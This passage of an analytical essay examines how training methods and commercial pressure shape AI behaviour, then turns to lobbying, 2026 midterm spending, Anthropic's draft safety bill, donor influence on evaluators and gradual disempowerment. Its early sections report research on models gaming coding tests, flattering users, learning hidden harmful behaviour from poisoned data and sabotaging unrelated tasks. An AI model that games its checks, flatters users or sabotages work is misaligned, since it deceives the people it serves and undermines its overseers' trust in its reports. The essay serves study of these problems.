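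A remedy that seems to work may hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, even though the question had nothing to do with food. The same happened after inoculation prompting, when instructions that merely resembled those used in training could set off the misbehaviour. The effect was smaller when the model learned from its own answers, which is closer to how companies train on coding tasks.

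Training a model to have a good character doesn't prevent the problem either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that a model trained to follow written principles still learned to cheat on coding tasks once training rewarded cheating, though some effects of the earlier training remained.

Researchers have reproduced the spread, but its size depends on the model, the tests and details of the training that nobody fully understands. Companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to know how often it happens in products.

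### Habits and goals

A trained habit is a tendency to behave a certain way in situations like those in training. A lasting goal is something a model pursues across many situations, finding new means when the old ones fail. For example, a model that praises people's business plans out of habit will keep praising them even when nobody can rate its answers. If its goal is to earn high ratings, it may drop the praise when there are no ratings to earn, and hide its mistakes when praise no longer earns them.

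Whether a model has learned a habit or a goal matters because a company can look for a habit in the situations it trained the model on, but a goal could affect the model's behavior in any situation. Most of the evidence on sycophancy fits a habit. The booking model began to discourage travel during training, which rewarded whatever still earned approval. It looks as if the model was finding a new way to reach an old goal, but the result doesn't show that a finished model would have searched for another way by itself.

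The sabotage that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported is harder to describe as a habit, since it happened in tasks unlike those in training. A simple desire for reward doesn't seem to explain it either, because models that had permission to game the tasks also earned rewards by gaming them but behaved much better elsewhere. Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn to associate cheating with other bad conduct from the text they first learn from, so learning to cheat brings out the other conduct too. That would be more a change of character than a plan, but it could be just as dangerous in a model that runs a company's computers.

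### Customers who object

Customers can punish both sycophancy and gaming. OpenAI withdrew its April update within days because users complained, and in August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusions. Businesses have a stronger reason to object, because a firm that asks a chatbot to review a contract loses money if the chatbot praises a bad clause, and software that only appears to pass its tests will fail in use.

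Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prevent gaming. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on an AI model, describes gaming as a defect that raises scores without improving the work. Its developers had a separate AI agent attack their training tasks and fixed the weaknesses it found, repeating this until the agent could no longer find a way to cheat. This protects against cheating that the agent can find, but subtler cheating may get past both the agent and the customer, particularly if the customer relies on tests similar to those used in training.

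Customers themselves may want a sycophantic model. Some users told OpenAI that GPT-5 felt cold and that they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that users could soon choose a friendlier personality. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from its remaining users, about 0.1% of the total. People who like being flattered are unlikely to leave because of it, so the risk of losing customers gives a company the least reason to protect the users whom flattery may hurt most.

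Regulators can act where customers don't. At the end of August 2026, the European Union classed ChatGPT as a very large online platform, the first chatbot with that status. OpenAI then had four months to start meeting extra duties, including identifying and reducing risks to users' mental well-being.

### Would a nonprofit have the same problems?

Some of these failures come from the training methods and would occur without any profit motive. Others need somebody to want the money.

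| Failure | Could a nonprofit using the same methods have it? | What commercial pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming coding tests | Yes, if its tests have loopholes | More training on tasks that customers pay for |
| Flattery learned from ratings | Yes, if it trains on ratings | A reason to use free ratings and to favour versions that bring people back |
| Misleading sales pitches | Only if it trains models to persuade | A direct reward for persuasion |
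| Answers that favour advertisers | Only if it sells advertising | Most of the incentive |

The clearest evidence for the first row comes from the AI Security Institute, a government body with no investors, whose models learned to exploit loopholes in their tasks. Its researchers had left the loopholes in on purpose, so the experiment shows that the training method is enough to cause the problem, but not that a careful nonprofit would run into it. A nonprofit might also count its users to impress donors, and then choose between versions of its chatbot much as OpenAI did.

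Money has more influence on how much a laboratory does to prevent these failures, and on how many people the failures affect. Checking every training task for loopholes takes time, and so does waiting to see how users are doing after several months instead of after one conversation. A small nonprofit could have made the same mistake that OpenAI made with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI delivered the resulting model to hundreds of millions of people in two days.

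## How accumulated wealth reaches lawmakers and safety researchers

Lawmakers can require an AI company to do safety work that its customers won't pay for, and outside researchers can tell the public when the company has neglected it. A rich company can spend money on both groups. If that leads to weaker rules or gentler criticism, the company may earn more and have more to spend next time.

This feedback loop has four steps, and each needs different evidence:

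1. An AI company's success makes the company, its investors or its staff richer. Accounts and share prices are enough to establish this.
2. They spend some of the money on lobbying, elections or research. Public filings reveal much of this spending, though some nonprofits that pay for political advertising don't have to name their donors.
3. The spending changes a rule or a researcher's judgment. To establish this, somebody has to work out what would have happened without the money.
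4. The change increases the company's later profits. This takes an estimate of what the stricter rule or harsher judgment would have cost.

Buying influence can pay even if it rarely works. Suppose a law would cost a company $5 billion, and $20 million of lobbying makes the law one percentage point less likely to pass. The lobbying saves the company $50 million on average, two and a half times what it spent. But nobody could detect a one-point change from what happens to a single bill.

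### Lobbying in Washington

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Both set quarterly records from July to September, when Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Nvidia spent $2.15 million in the same quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes a watchdog group's higher total of $7.5 million to differences in how the companies account for lobbying.

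These sums are small for such companies. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about 17 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue. Older technology companies have spent similar sums for years. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

Lobbying isn't always an attempt to weaken safety rules. Anthropic's latest filing covers export controls, children's online safety and a bill that would make data centre developers pay for their electricity. OpenAI's covers legal protection for competitors who share information, and they might need that protection to cooperate on safety.

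Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that the companies had clearly lost their fight to have Congress block state AI laws. But she attributed the mildness of federal regulation to their lobbying, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. She may be right, though the Trump administration also had its own reasons for wanting light rules, including competition with China. Lobbying also did not protect Anthropic in June, when the government used export controls to stop the release of its Fable model.

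### The 2026 midterm elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. In 2026, two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI. Leading the Future wanted a single, light set of national rules, while Public First wanted stricter oversight. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

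The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before the last two of Leading the Future's races were called.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Donors with a stake in AI | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
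| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws.

The networks clashed most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much on the race. The result may still have frightened other politicians, but it also led OpenAI's staff to object so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Meta also took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political groups, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand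 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

By the autumn, open support from the AI industry had become a liability. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a late-October analysis in which The Intercept found that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who publicly backed state AI regulation anyway.

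Some individuals spent much more than either network. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million (NDTV Profit). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). The Democrats won decisively. These donors care about many issues besides AI, so their totals overstate what they spent to influence AI policy.

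Money may do more to stop a law than to pass one. If a bill has a 60% chance of getting through each of the House, the Senate and the White House, its overall chance is about 22%. Supporters who guarantee its approval at one stage raise that to only 36%, while opponents who guarantee its defeat at one stage kill the bill. Leading the Future could therefore lose most of its important races and still get much of what its donors want.

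The timing of a policy change is weak evidence that money caused it. In late 2025, a committee linked to Leading the Future spent $118,350 on a campaign against Bores. Shortly afterwards, news emerged that New York's governor was considering weakening his bill, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The governor could have been responding to the campaign, to lobbyists or to her own doubts about the bill.

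### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its main provisions:

- Developers would have to test their frontier models, disclose the findings and have independent evaluators examine them. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.
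- An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend one.
- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
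- The law would override some state AI laws.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said other frontier companies had not done as much. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, because the draft gave the government less power to write rules and shut down models. The draft also didn't require evaluators to have a licence, so Bullock expected them to compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome inspections.

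Other critics were angrier. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, said the draft would leave people less protected than they are now. By his reading, it would stop states from suspending dangerous models and direct the federal judge to consider how a suspension would harm the developer. thezvi concluded that Anthropic's policy team had put business interests ahead of safety.

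The draft also fell short of Anthropic's own standard. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) said that Congress should override state law only if the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. The framework covered a fourth danger, AI that automates research, which worsens the others, and it suggested licensing evaluators. The requirement to go to court departed less from the framework, which had already listed it as an option.

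Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted and that it would revise the wording on state laws. He said the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came from California law but that it was probably time to reconsider them. An earlier bipartisan draft in Congress used the same numbers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), so the thresholds are poor evidence that Anthropic wanted special treatment. But they are high enough that the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met them, although Cimino says the draft would have required OpenAI to report it.

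Cimino said that the government needed a way to suspend models quickly, but that courts should guard against abuse of that power. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want that protection, but also one that isn't simply about profit, because the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. The weak licensing rules are harder to defend on those grounds, because licences could restrain careless evaluators without letting anyone shut down a model.

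The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to ask for, but Congress hadn't passed it, so it doesn't show that the company's money changed the law.

#### Why a company might ask for regulation

Models of AI races predict that companies will sincerely want rules that also bind their rivals. Anthropic made this argument when it endorsed SB 53, California's AI safety law, saying that without such a law companies might cut back on safety "in order to compete". Its record gives the argument some support. In 2025 it angered the White House by lobbying against a federal ban on state AI laws (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*). It also backed a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI objected to (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*).

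A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic wants strict rules to keep out newcomers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company's June proposals would revive this accusation. The proposals don't fit it well, because they would exempt most start-ups. They apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. However, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, complained that the October draft would cover many more companies and harm start-ups.

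A company can also want a common rule but prefer a mild one. Suppose a strict rule would cost each of two rivals $3 billion and a mild one $1 billion. Neither rule would put either company at a disadvantage to the other, but each company would rather save the $2 billion. A company's support for regulation in general is therefore weaker evidence of its motives than the particular limits it accepts.

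### Donations to the groups that judge AI companies

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the price of the public offering, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. Nolan reported in late November that Anthropic's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

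Most of this money may go to causes that have nothing to do with AI, such as global health and animal welfare. But AI safety is a small field, so even a small share would matter. If 1% of $112 billion went to it over ten years, the field would receive $112 million a year. The money will take time to arrive, since many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, points out that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

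Some of the likely recipients assess Anthropic's work. The company's safety policy recommends outside reviewers who have no financial interest in it, but a reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares can still depend on donations from employees who do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 revision and is married to Anthropic's president, noted that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do such reviews, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

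This dependence could affect research even if no donor asks for a favourable report and no researcher changes their mind. Suppose ten groups each start with $1 million a year. Five of them help companies test models, and five argue that companies should stop training them. Donors who work in AI increase funding by 30% a year for the first five groups and by 10% for the others. After five years, the groups that help with testing receive about 70% of the money.

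Critics say something like this already happens. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her organisation. Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, though they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. A refusal alone wouldn't prove the accusation, because a funder might also reject a group it considers ineffective. Better evidence would come from comparing how groups with and without such funding judged the same model, or from tracking groups' funding after they criticised a donor's employer.

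So far, expected donations haven't silenced Anthropic's critics. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had already broken with the company. But donors haven't given away most of the new money yet, so researchers have had little chance to become dependent on it.

Defenders of the donations can reply that the money pays for work few others would fund. Research on preventing rare catastrophes benefits everyone, so no single customer has much reason to buy it. Coefficient's predecessor was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Governments also pay for some of this work, including the tests that Britain's AI Security Institute runs on new models.

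A reviewer with a conflict of interest can be better than none. Suppose a model has ten serious faults, and a reviewer who depends on the company's staff reports six of them. The public learns of six faults it would otherwise have missed. But if lawmakers then decide not to pay for an independent reviewer who would have reported nine, the public learns of three fewer faults.

Accepting the money doesn't require letting donors choose who gets it. Anthropic's framework suggests that companies pay into a common fund and that a government agency assign highly rated evaluators at random. An evaluator that published a harsh report would then be less likely to lose its income.

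### Gradual disempowerment

Lobbyists and donors compete for influence with voters, whom lawmakers still have reasons to fear. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken those reasons until people lose control of their own institutions, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly.
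2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. AI will become able to do most of this work more cheaply, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to object.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on politics, and governments can then favour them.
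6. The loss could therefore become permanent, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an existential catastrophe.

A government could come to depend less on its people if less of its tax revenue came from their wages. Suppose a government raises $80 billion a year from wages and $20 billion from company profits. A strike that cuts wages by a quarter costs it $20 billion, a fifth of its revenue. If AI then takes over most work and the government raises $10 billion from wages and $90 billion from AI companies, the same strike costs it only $2.5 billion. The government would then worry much more about a single AI company that pays $30 billion and threatens to move abroad than about the strike.

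Oil states are a partial precedent, because a government funded by oil has less need to tax its people or win their consent. But Norway has stayed democratic with a great deal of oil. It had strong institutions before it found any, which suggests that countries could protect themselves by acting before the money arrives.

One objection to the second premise is that political power doesn't depend on work. Retired people produce little that a government can tax, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves. No democracy has had to function when hardly anyone's labour mattered, so there is no close historical test of either view.

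People could also keep economic power without working if they owned part of the AI companies, through pension funds or a public investment fund. That would work only if ownership were widespread and the law kept protecting it. According to Futurism, Amodei worries that a few people could become rich enough to "break society". The founders' pledges would spread some of the benefits, but the founders would still decide who received them.

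The third premise may be too pessimistic about human work. People may keep preferring human carers, teachers or judges, and the law can reserve some jobs for humans. But these jobs would preserve people's influence only if they were important enough for a strike to hurt.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that well-aligned AI would help people notice the danger and resist it. A voter with an excellent AI adviser could understand a bill, spot a misleading advertisement and organise with others. But companies and governments would have advisers too, and probably better ones. A model that faithfully serves its owner would not stop its owner from using it against everyone else. The objection is therefore strongest if ordinary people can use models about as good as those that powerful institutions use.

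In the 2026 midterms, voters rejected many of the candidates whom technology billionaires supported, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. This is evidence against the idea that AI wealth already controls politics. But companies and governments still needed people's work and taxes in 2026, so the elections don't test what would happen once that need ended.
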